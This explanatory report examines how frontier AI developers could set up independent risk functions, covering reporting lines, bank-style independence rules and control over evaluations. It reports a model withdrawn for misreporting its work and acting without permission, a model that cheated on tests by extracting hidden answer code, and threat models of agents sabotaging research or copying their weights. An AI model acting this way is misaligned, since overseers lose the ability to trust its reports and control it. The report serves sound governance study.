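# Independent risk functions at frontier AI developers: authority, reporting lines and exceptions to safety limits

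## What is an independent risk function at an AI developer?

An independent risk function is a unit inside a company that assesses the risks the company is taking, challenges the people who take them, and does not report to those people. Such units are common in banks. At a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, the unit would judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release, while colleagues with a stake in the decision wait to go ahead.

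Clear examples of independent risk functions at AI developers are hard to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers and found none that set up a central risk function. This finding covers only what companies have committed to in those policies, and they may do things that the policies leave out.

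### The decisions at issue

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, outside people and organisations get access. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

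Release is the most visible of these decisions. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that this was because the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

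A company also decides whether its own staff may use a model, and may have to reverse that decision. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model designed for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

A developer can also pause training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models OpenAI meant to deploy next. During the pause, OpenAI hardened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

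Training and internal use call for risk decisions because a model could cause harm before the public has access to it. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an AI agent working inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to outside hardware. It could do some of this even during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, whereas an aircraft endangers people mainly once it flies. A risk function with a say only over AI releases would therefore miss a good part of the risk.

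### Evaluations, safety limits and frameworks

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well a safeguard holds. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability, such as by giving it tools or more computing time. If they make too little effort, a dangerous model can look safe. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that testers should try as hard as a real attacker would. They also argue that developers should repeat the tests during training and at fixed intervals afterwards, because better prompts and tools can make a model more capable without further training. Besides evaluations, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, experience with deployed models, monitoring after release and incident investigations as evidence.

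A safety limit is a stated level of capability, risk or safeguard failure beyond which the company says it will not proceed without further action. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar sequence across its members, in which reaching a capability threshold triggers closer scrutiny and then someone decides whether the safeguards make it acceptable to go on. That decision depends heavily on judgment, since the criteria are phrases like "sufficiently minimize". Campos and colleagues would reduce the need for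 judgment by fixing a tolerable level of risk in advance and deriving paired thresholds from it. In their invented example, a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks may go ahead only under a specified level of security, chosen to keep the yearly chance of major economic damage under 1%. They concede that nobody can yet confidently link test scores to probabilities in this way.

Developers set out their tests, limits and intended responses in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they tend to share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and some form of internal and external oversight. The frameworks cover oversight in less detail than the decision on whether to proceed. Stelling and colleagues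 gave ten of the twelve frameworks at least half marks for their protocols on that decision, but the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

### The three lines

Companies usually decide where a risk function sits by using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would fill each line at an AI company.

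| Part of the company | Job | Who does it at an AI developer | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Takes risks and manages them | Research and product teams, up to the chief technology or scientific officer | Chief executive |
| Second line (the risk function) | Sets standards, advises, monitors and challenges | Risk team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff who advise but do not decide | Chief executive, with a further line to the board's risk committee |
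| Third line | Checks whether the other two work | Internal audit | Board, usually through its audit committee |
| Board | Oversees management | Directors | Shareholders and other stakeholders |

Under this model, the research and product teams remain responsible for safety. A research lead who builds a risky AI model still has to manage its risks, even though the company has a risk function. The chief risk officer described by Campos and colleagues is responsible for the company's risk management process, but does not own any particular risk or make the decisions that create it. This separation protects the officer's judgement, but it also means that a textbook risk function can object to a launch without being able to prevent it.

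Real roles at AI developers fit the scheme only roughly. The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) include overseeing the company's safety policy and approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first or second line. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as company leaders from several departments who recommend safeguards. Management may accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The SAG therefore does second-line work, but whether it has second-line independence depends on who sits on it and what else they are responsible for.

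### Safety teams and outside evaluators

A risk function does a different job from a safety research team, so a company with a large safety research team does not necessarily have a risk function. Safety researchers develop ways of training models to behave well, monitors that track what the models do, and filters that block misuse. Launch decisions depend on these safeguards. If the same team also decides whether the safeguards are good enough, it is judging its own work, however conscientious its members are.

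OpenAI's monitoring rules are an example of first-line safety taken seriously. Help Net Security reports that automated systems pass likely violations of critical security boundaries to safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People close to the work are the right ones to carry out this demanding rule, but someone else should decide whether 30 minutes is short enough and whether the monitor catches what it should. Schuett generally advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely regard themselves as responsible for risk management.

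An outside evaluator is more independent of a developer than an internal risk function is, but has less access to its work. Developers have commissioned METR to test for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for deception, and Irregular for hacking ability. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) observes that this work is limited to narrow technical areas and seldom covers the company's controls or its internal use of unreleased models. Outsiders may also lack context, and a company may not want to show them its most sensitive research. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference. An internal risk function could follow a model from the planning of a training run onward and attend the meetings where people decide what to do with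 it.

### The conflict of interest and three powers

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that a developer can both create a technology and be its main assessor. The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside the company, where the people who know most about a model have often spent months building it, and their deadlines and standing depend on its release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, which leaves little time to deal with a disappointing test result. Risk can be underestimated even when no one acts in bad faith. Campos and colleagues note that when every level of management has reasons to pass on good news, senior leaders receive only a fraction of what they need to know, and so underestimate the risk.

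Three powers largely determine whether a risk function can do anything about this.

An independent risk function's authority depends partly on who chooses the tests, who decides how much effort goes into eliciting the model's capabilities, and who is allowed to change either once results start coming in. If the team that wants to launch the model controls the tests, it may never record a breach (a result beyond a safety limit).

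Another is the power to report directly to the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them, so a risk function that reports to them directly can give them findings that no one else has softened. But Schuett relays a warning from research on financial firms that risk staff, too, may see only what the business chooses to show them, and may not realise it.

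The last is power over exceptions. A limit exception is a recorded, approved and time-limited permission to proceed despite a breach. Companies sometimes have good reason to grant one, such as a faulty test. But a limit is only advisory if the sponsor of a launch can approve exceptions to it.

These powers depend on each other. A veto over exceptions is of little use if the function does not control the tests, because it may never learn of a breach. A power that exists on paper may also work differently in practice from one that has been used against a chief executive's wishes.

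### How the idea passed from finance to AI

The origins of the three lines model are unclear. Schuett traces a similar approach to a 1999 document of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, and says the model was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators blamed the crisis on failures of risk management and began to recommend the model. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents familiar with the model said their organisation followed it.

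When Schuett looked in 2022, the big technology companies had internal auditors but apparently did not use the three lines model, and smaller AI laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to have neither. He proposed that they adopt the model, and argued for its third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). He acknowledged that his argument rested on plausibility. He found no good studies showing that the model reduces risk in any industry, and doubted that findings from elsewhere would apply directly to companies built around research.

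Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, expanded the proposal in 2025, drawing on aviation and nuclear power as well as finance. They paired the risk function with explicit risk tolerances and measurable thresholds, so that it would have definite standards to hold management to. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord containing a simpler version of the idea. It calls for an internal team to check that safety controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

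### The case against

Research teams may handle safety better than a separate function would. The people training a model notice odd behaviour first and can act on it within minutes. At OpenAI in 2026, internal use exposed the long-running model's failures, and researchers raised concerns before GPT-6.1 Astra was withdrawn. A separate function could make matters worse if researchers came to see safety as another department's job. Critics of the three lines model in banking have long complained that it creates this false sense of security and that its extra layers add cost and delay.

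Knowledge is the harder problem. Schuett reviews past failures of the three lines model, including a second line that lacked the skill to challenge the first. The gap could be wide in AI, because someone who cannot tell whether testers drew out a model's best performance has to ask the testers. A company can close the gap by hiring risk staff from its own research teams, but the second line may then be so close to the risk-takers that it absorbs their attitudes, which is another failure Schuett lists.

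Schuett replies that these are faults in how companies set the model up. That is true but only a partial answer, since almost any arrangement works with the right people. A better reply is that the risk function adds a check for when the research teams, or the executives above them, would rather not stop. It does not have to replace the teams' own safety work. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence on that point, because management ended up agreeing with the researchers, and an independent function would be worth having when management disagrees.

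## To whom should a risk function report, and what makes it independent?

Whether a head of risk can resist a chief executive who wants to launch a model depends on things such as who can fire the head of risk and who sets the risk function's budget. A company can get some of these right and others wrong, so it helps to treat independence as several conditions and check each one.

### The conditions of independence

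If the chief executive alone can dismiss the head of risk, the head of risk can object only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. If the board must approve a dismissal, the chief executive has to explain it to directors, who can ask what the head of risk had objected to. Appointment matters too, because a chief executive who makes the choice alone can pick someone unlikely to object.

Pay and budget can have the same effect less visibly. Even if the head of risk keeps the job, a unit that is too small cannot check anything. At an AI developer, the budget has to cover computing time as well as salaries, because without computing time the unit cannot repeat a test it doubts. If the head of research allocates that time, the unit has to rely on the goodwill of the person whose work it is checking.

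The head of risk also needs to meet directors without management in the room, because people soften what they say about a boss who is listening. These meetings work best on a fixed schedule. If the head of risk has to ask for one, the chief executive will take the request as a sign of a dispute.

The risk unit needs to read the test logs, the incident reports and the records of how staff use unreleased models. This access is easy to overlook because it does not appear on an organisation chart. If the unit receives only a summary from the research team, it cannot check it against the underlying records, however senior the unit's head is.

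The condition on equity is probably the hardest for an AI developer to meet. A bank can set a risk officer's pay without linking it to the profits of the trading desk they oversee. A frontier developer has, in effect, one business, so any shares its risk staff hold gain value from releases they may have to oppose. The company can easily ban bonuses tied to a launch date, but banning shares for risk staff is harder because skilled people could then earn far more on the research team. A compromise is to give risk staff shares that they cannot sell for several years, which would lose value if a release went badly wrong. But the share price would reflect only the harm to the company, and a model could do much greater harm to everyone else.

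### What bank rules prescribe

Written rules for banks cover most of these points. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) gives guidance for banks worldwide. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and has set "heightened standards" for the larger ones. The table compares the two sets of expectations for a bank's head of risk, usually called the chief risk officer.

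| Condition | Basel Committee | OCC |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Board or its risk committee approves; the bank announces a removal publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | Board or its risk committee approves |
| Pay and budget | Board or its risk committee approves both | Board or its risk committee approves pay; no rule on who sets the budget |
| Access to directors | Unrestricted, with the option of meeting them without executive directors | Unrestricted |
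| Data | Access to all necessary information | Business units report on their own risk limits at least quarterly |
| Other duties | No second executive job and no responsibility for revenue | No business-unit executive may oversee the risk unit |
| Incentives | Pay of risk staff does not depend on the business they oversee | Pay in business units takes account of problems that risk staff and auditors find |

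Neither text has a specific rule on shares held by risk staff, so AI developers would have to write their own.

The OCC goes further than the Basel Committee on disagreements. It says the risk unit should tell both the chief executive and the board if its assessment differs significantly from a business unit's. The risk unit should also tell the board if its assessment differs from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive is ignoring the bank's risk rules or letting others ignore them. Making these reports a routine duty spares risk staff the awkward personal choice of whether to make them.

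The Basel text is part of a consolidation of older guidance, published in draft in February 2026 and open for comment until 26 June (Basel Committee, 2026). The Committee cut the volume of its guidance by about 75% and did not intend to add new expectations. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) was still listed as "current" in July 2026. For a developer looking for a model to copy, it makes little difference which of the two formally applies. Neither has legal force, and the Committee's reviews of whether countries have adopted its standards do not cover guidelines (Basel Committee, *Basel Consolidated Guidelines*).

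The OCC's standards were in force in August 2026 for banks with average assets of at least $50 billion. The OCC had dropped reputation risk from the list of risks to manage in its earlier edition (OCC, 2023) but kept the conditions of independence. It may soon apply the standards to far fewer banks. It proposed in the Federal Register (2025) to raise the threshold to $700 billion, citing the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own standards. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) forecasts a fall from 38 covered banks to 8, while Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* counts organisations and forecasts a fall from 31 to 5. The OCC had apparently not finalised the change by November 2026.

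Under a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, have already narrowed their enforcement to concentrate on material financial risk. They give less weight to faults in policies or processes alone, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs*. Examiners can still comment on lesser weaknesses, but a bank need not take these comments to its board, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs*. The regulators would therefore probably not take enforcement action over a poorly placed risk officer without some sign of financial harm.

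An AI developer that borrows from bank rules is drawing on a system that US regulators now consider too burdensome for most banks. The OCC's examples of excessive detail include its rules on when risk staff must report to the board. The OCC objects to the burden, though, and still thinks the standards may be justified for the largest and most complex banks. The leading AI developers are arguably closer to those banks than to a mid-sized lender, given the harm that one bad decision could do.

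### Four reporting lines

The head of risk could report to the head of research. Risk staff would then hear about a strange test result the same day, attend the planning meetings and be able to get a problem fixed without a formal dispute. But the head of research would set the pay and prospects of people who are supposed to judge the head of research's projects. The OCC rules out the equivalent arrangement at a bank. A small company might still start this way, but it would have a safety team in the first line and no independent risk function.

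Reporting to the chief executive gives the risk unit rank, a view of the whole company, and quick access to someone who can order a research team to stop. This works well when the unit is in dispute with a research team, but badly when the chief executive is pushing for the launch. India's central bank allowed the arrangement in 2017 rules on the condition, reported by Business Standard, that the board's risk committee meet the chief risk officer without the chief executive at least once a quarter.

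A risk function that reports only to the board has the most protection from management. The Basel Committee recommends that the chief risk officer report directly to the board or its risk committee. But part-time directors cannot supervise a unit from day to day, resolve its disputes over computing time or notice when colleagues stop inviting it to meetings. Researchers may come to see the unit's staff as inspectors and tell them less. Directors may also start running the company themselves. Banking Exchange's *Board view on OCC's heightened risk management guidelines* reports that bank directors asked the OCC, while it was drafting its standards, to make clear that boards should not take on management's responsibilities. A unit that answers only to the board also starts to resemble internal audit, which checks work after the fact.

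The last option is to split the reporting line, so that the head of risk reports to the chief executive on daily matters and directly to the board on risk. Bahrain's central bank rulebook has the chief risk officer report to the risk committee "without impediment" and to the chief executive for administration. The OCC's standards do much the same by placing the head of risk one level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board. This keeps the risk function involved in the company's daily work and lets it reach the board without going through the chief executive.

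The weakness of a split reporting line is that the head of risk may never use the direct line to the board. The chief executive is there every day and the directors are not, so going to the board feels disloyal and may be held against the head of risk later. A split line therefore needs fixed private meetings with the board and a duty to report disagreements, so that going to the board becomes routine. Without these, it is hard to distinguish from reporting only to the chief executive. If both are in place, a split line looks like the best choice for an AI developer, because the risk unit needs daily contact with research to understand what it is judging.

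In mid-2025 the leading developers had at most part of a reporting line from a risk officer to a board committee. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published scores for five developers that July. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer with enough resources, but 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions. OpenAI scored 0% and 90% on the same measures. Roughly, then, Anthropic had an officer to send reports, while OpenAI had a committee to receive them. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero on both measures.

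### How much bad news reaches the board

A direct line to the board matters because managers in between can hold back bad news, perhaps because it seems to need another week of checking. As an invented example, suppose a tester finds something alarming and there are three layers of management between the tester and the board. If the manager at each layer passes on bad news 80% of the time, the chance that the board hears about the finding is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

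If a risk unit also reads the test logs itself and reports the news directly to the board 80% of the time, the board misses the news only when both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.488 × 0.2, or just under 10%, so the board hears the news about 90% of the time.

Suppose instead that the risk unit cannot see the logs and learns of problems from the first layer of management. Both routes then depend on the same manager. If that manager speaks up, the news must still get through either the two remaining layers (64%) or the risk unit (80%). The overall chance that it gets through is 0.8 × (1 − 0.36 × 0.2), or about 74%. The risk unit reports to the same people in both cases, but without its own access to the data it adds about 40% less to the chance that the news gets through.

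The calculation assumes that each person either passes on the news in full or withholds it, and decides independently of the others. In practice, managers are more likely to pass on a milder version, so the board may hear of a problem without grasping how bad it is. A direct line from the risk unit to the board could also improve reporting through managers, because a manager who knows that the board will hear anyway has less reason to keep quiet.

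### What a useful board report contains

Directors can also miss a problem if it appears deep in a long report. The Basel Committee wants risk reports to be concise, in order of priority and set in context. They should cover where the bank stands against its limits, any breaches and the plans for dealing with them, and any decision to exceed a limit temporarily. They should also describe weaknesses in the risk estimates and the assumptions behind them.

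For an AI developer, this would mean a few pages covering:

- how close each model in training or use is to each safety limit, and how that has changed since the last report;
- every breach, and every limit exception still in force, with the name of the person who approved it and the date it runs out;
- how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what they did not test;
- incidents, near misses and overdue fixes;
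- any disagreement between the head of risk and the head of research or chief executive, with each side in its own words;
- the decisions management expects to make before the next report.

A few details can separate a good entry from a poor one. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical limit of 60% on a set of hacking tasks. A report could truthfully state that a new model is below that limit. A more useful report would add that the model solved 52% of the tasks, that its predecessor solved 31%, that the testers had only four days, and that the head of risk expects two more weeks of effort to take the score past 60%. Without these details, directors would have no reason to ask for the two weeks.

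Timing is also a problem. The OCC asks for reports at least quarterly, which suits a loan book. If major models appear roughly every 110 days, the estimate Gomez and colleagues cite, a quarterly report would arrive about once per model, quite possibly after the launch. The Basel Committee also expects risk staff to bring urgent matters to senior management, and where appropriate to the board, without waiting for the next scheduled report. Risk staff at an AI developer would probably use this urgent route for most important decisions.

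### When the board is weak

All of this relies on directors who can understand the report and act on it.

A board's lack of expertise is the easier problem to solve. The Basel Committee expects a board to have the skills that the bank's size, complexity and risks call for, and to draw on outside experts as needed. The OCC expects all directors to receive continuing training. Few directors of any company can tell a thorough test of an AI model from a weak one, and those who cannot will tend to believe whoever explains things most fluently, often the chief executive. An AI developer's board could hire its own technical adviser, who would not depend on management for work. Directors without technical knowledge can also ask who disagreed and why.

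Dependence on a founder is harder to fix. The Basel Committee tells boards to make sure directors chosen by a powerful shareholder understand their duty to the whole bank. It also wants the nomination committee to keep any one person from dominating the board. Both are reasonable, but a founder who controls most of the votes can usually replace directors who refuse to dismiss the head of risk. The OCC's minimum of two independent directors would not help much, since the rest of the board could outvote them.

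Even a capable and independent board may be unable to replace the chief executive. If staff and investors would leave with the chief executive, dismissal could wreck the company the directors are supposed to protect. A chief executive who knows this can overrule the head of risk with little fear of dismissal. The board still has smaller sanctions, such as delaying a launch, cutting a bonus or commissioning an outside review, and it is more likely to use them because they do less damage.

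Banks also answer to an outside supervisor. Under the Basel guidelines, a bank has to discuss the removal of its chief risk officer with its supervisor, and the OCC expects banks to have rules on when to tell it about a breach. If the board doesn't back the head of risk, the supervisor may therefore still hear their concerns. A developer that copies only the internal reporting line leaves out this external oversight.

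### Distance from the work and knowledge of it

Steps that shield the risk unit from the research teams' influence also make it harder for the unit to know what those teams are doing. Banks have tried to reduce this problem by moving staff between business and risk jobs. The Basel Committee says this can raise the standing of risk work and help each side understand the other, but that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run or helped to approve.

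Applied strictly at an AI developer, that rule could exclude the people best able to judge the next model. A bank has many business lines, so a former mortgage lender can oversee credit cards. A frontier developer may have one main series of models, each built on the last, and nearly every experienced researcher has worked on it. A narrower rule seems more workable. Researchers could join the risk unit for a couple of years but could not assess a component or safeguard they had built. Risk staff could also sit with a research team throughout a training run while the head of risk decides their pay and promotion.

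The same tension affects the head of risk's part in launch decisions. A head of risk who attends the meetings learns more, but one who votes for a launch may be slow to criticise it later. Basel guidance describes this problem on bank committees that approve loans, and reports that some banks prefer to let the chief risk officer veto a loan but not approve one. An AI developer could likewise let the head of risk block a launch, which is more than the textbook role allows, while requiring the executive who wanted the launch to approve it. The head of risk would then have no earlier approval to defend if the model caused problems.

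## Who decides how a model is tested, and who may change the test?

A head of risk who can block a launch will usually do so because of a test result, and the people who design the test strongly influence that result. The way cheating was scored made a large difference when METR (2026) measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. With the same test runs, leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

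METR did not trust any of the three figures. It relied on other evidence, including test scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. If a research team had picked the scoring rule and given the head of risk only the lowest figure, the head of risk would still have had formal authority over the verdict but almost nothing left to decide.

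### The choices that move a result

Testers start from a threat model, an account of who could do harm with an AI model and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes one about people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and another about well-funded teams trying to develop a new one. A model that could help a beginner might be little use to a specialist, so it could score poorly on a test designed around specialists and still be dangerous.

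The test tasks serve as a proxy for the threat. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for a hypothetical developer, sets a measurable limit for the danger of automated cyberattacks. A model reaches the limit if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. If the limit used four-hour challenges instead, the developer would reach it sooner.

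The number of attempts a model gets can matter as much as elicitation effort. Suppose a model solves 17% of its tasks with one attempt at each. If it gets three attempts and one success is enough, its expected score could be anywhere from 17% to about 43%. It stays at 17% if the model always solves the same tasks and never the others, and reaches about 43% if the model has a 17% chance at every task on every attempt, since 1 − 0.83³ is about 0.43. The right number of attempts for a test depends on the threat. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked can try hundreds of times, but another attacker may get only one chance.

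Testers also need the right version of the model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on dangerous tasks, even though someone who stole it could remove the refusals. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer restrictions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is the safer error, but if a developer keeps training a model after the tests, the results can understate what the released model can do.

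Finally, a developer that sets its own pass mark can also change it. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. In May 2026 the company changed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's models may significantly help people making such weapons and still not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, and the old wording was vague. Even so, a model that might have breached the old limit can be within the new one without any change to the model or the tests.

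### One score, several verdicts

The treatment of uncertainty is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Suppose the safety limit is a 20% success rate on hacking tasks, and a model passes 17 of 100. The 100 tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have set, so the model's true success rate may be higher or lower than 17%. One standard way to calculate the likely range is the Wilson interval:

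(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.17), n is the number of tasks (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 10.9% to 25.5%. Whether the model has breached the limit now depends on a rule unrelated to the model.

| Rule for staying within the limit | Highest passing score out of 100 | Verdict on a score of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The point estimate is no higher than 20% | 20 | Within the limit |
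| The point estimate is no higher than 15%, leaving a safety margin | 15 | Breach |
| The upper end of the interval is no higher than 20% | 12 | Breach |
| The lower end of the interval is no higher than 20% | 27 | Within the limit |

A rule that uses only the lower end of the interval puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. It also favors small tests, because fewer tasks make a wider interval. Under a rule that uses the upper end, a model with a true success rate of 17% would fail a small test about nine times in ten. But if the model passed 170 of 1,000 tasks, the upper end would fall to about 19.5%, which is within the limit. The best argument for this stricter rule is that it gives the team that wants to launch a reason to pay for a larger test.

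Neither rule corrects for a badly run test, because the interval covers only chance variation in which tasks the testers drew. If they left out a technique that would have raised the model's score to 30%, an upper end of 25.5% is falsely reassuring.

A similar dispute arose over Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic judged that the model did not meet it. thezvi objected that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. The comparison is rough, since METR's estimate concerned a different internal model. Anthropic had also made clear in July 2026 that a large speed-up from AI would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing, which probably matters more to the verdict than METR's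 estimate.

### Effective challenge

Banks face a related problem because they use statistical models to estimate their risks, and a bank that dislikes an estimate can change the model behind it. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. A "model" in this guidance is the measuring tool, so its counterpart at an AI developer is the evaluation, not the AI model being tested.

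*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011) says that effective challenge of a model depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are better when they did not build the model and have no stake in whether it passes. They need enough technical skill to criticise it. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior management, and the best evidence of it is a record of models that the bank changed because of their work. An AI developer's board could ask its head of risk for a similar record of evaluations changed because of the risk function's work. If the record showed no changes over several generations of models, either the tests were remarkably good or the developer was ignoring the risk function.

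The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that people are less likely to question an estimate that works in their favour. In AI testing, a research team will search hard for a bug when a test shows a breach of a safety limit, and much less hard when the score is well below the limit. Even if every correction is honest, the corrections will tend to lower the measured risk, so someone also has to look for errors that understate the risk.

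On 17 April 2026 the bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, along with two OCC documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new text keeps the idea of effective challenge and describes it in much the same way, as requiring expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. The regulators now put less weight on organisational structure and state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is. This is partly a change of emphasis, since independence was already judged by actions and outcomes under the 2011 text.

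The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

### Powers over the method

A risk function would have the broadest power over tests if it wrote the standard they must meet. METR's example framework shows what such a standard might contain. Its hypothetical developer runs quick tests at each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and again before a model gets new tools or more teams get access to it. The developer makes a full assessment before release and, for its most capable models, generally every six months. The standard also covers who is qualified to test, how much effort testers must make and how large the safety margins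 should be.

A general standard still leaves room for choice in each test, so the risk function could also approve the test plan before anyone sees results. The plan would set the tasks, the number of attempts, how to score cheating and the rule for handling uncertainty. In the example of 17 passes out of 100, approving the rule in advance would decide the outcome, because nobody could later pick one to suit the score. If something happens that the plan doesn't cover, testers can report the result under their usual rule alongside the alternatives, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

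Rerunning tests helps to catch mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its evaluation and other processes while developing Mythos Preview. It thought the errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that more capable models would need more rigour.

Reruns can also be abused. Suppose a model's true success rate is 22%, above the 20% limit. It has about a 37% chance of scoring 20 or lower on 100 randomly drawn tasks. If the research team can run three separate sets and report only the lowest score, the chance that the model appears to be within the limit rises to about 75%. A risk function that wanted to stop a launch could likewise report only the highest score. Whoever reruns a test should have to report every run.

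The risk function could also reject a result as unsound. The 2011 bank guidance gave validators a comparable role. Under that guidance, a bank should tightly restrict a model with significant faults, or not use it at all, until the faults are fixed. A head of risk would probably find it easier to tell a chief executive to repeat a test than to say no.

The research team could get around these controls by replacing a test that is about to show a breach, so the risk function also needs a say over changes of method. The 2011 guidance recommended comparing the forecasts of a bank's old and adjusted models with what happened. An AI developer could likewise run the old and new tests on the same AI model and report both scores. If the new test gave a much lower score, the research team would have to explain why.

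A risk function that held all these powers and also ran the tests would be checking its own work. A more sensible split is for safety researchers to build and run the tests, while the risk function approves plans and changes and reruns a sample. If it can have only some of these powers, the most important are probably approving plans and approving changes, because it would use them before anyone knows which choice favours the launch.

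### Anthropic's missed commitments in 2024

Anthropic's experience shows that much can go wrong in model testing without bad intentions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months and specified some of the methods. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance.

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It explained that the delay let its teams improve their elicitation.
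- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step).
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy with others that it considered stronger. An ambiguity in the policy could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first.
- In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety buffer, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Its techniques could not predict that far ahead with confidence.

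Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day lapse was trivial, and the new tasks may well have been better. The missing techniques are more worrying because leaving them out biases a test towards a low score. Anthropic believed the risk of a substantial understatement was low, but rerunning the tests with the techniques included would have been the surest way to check.

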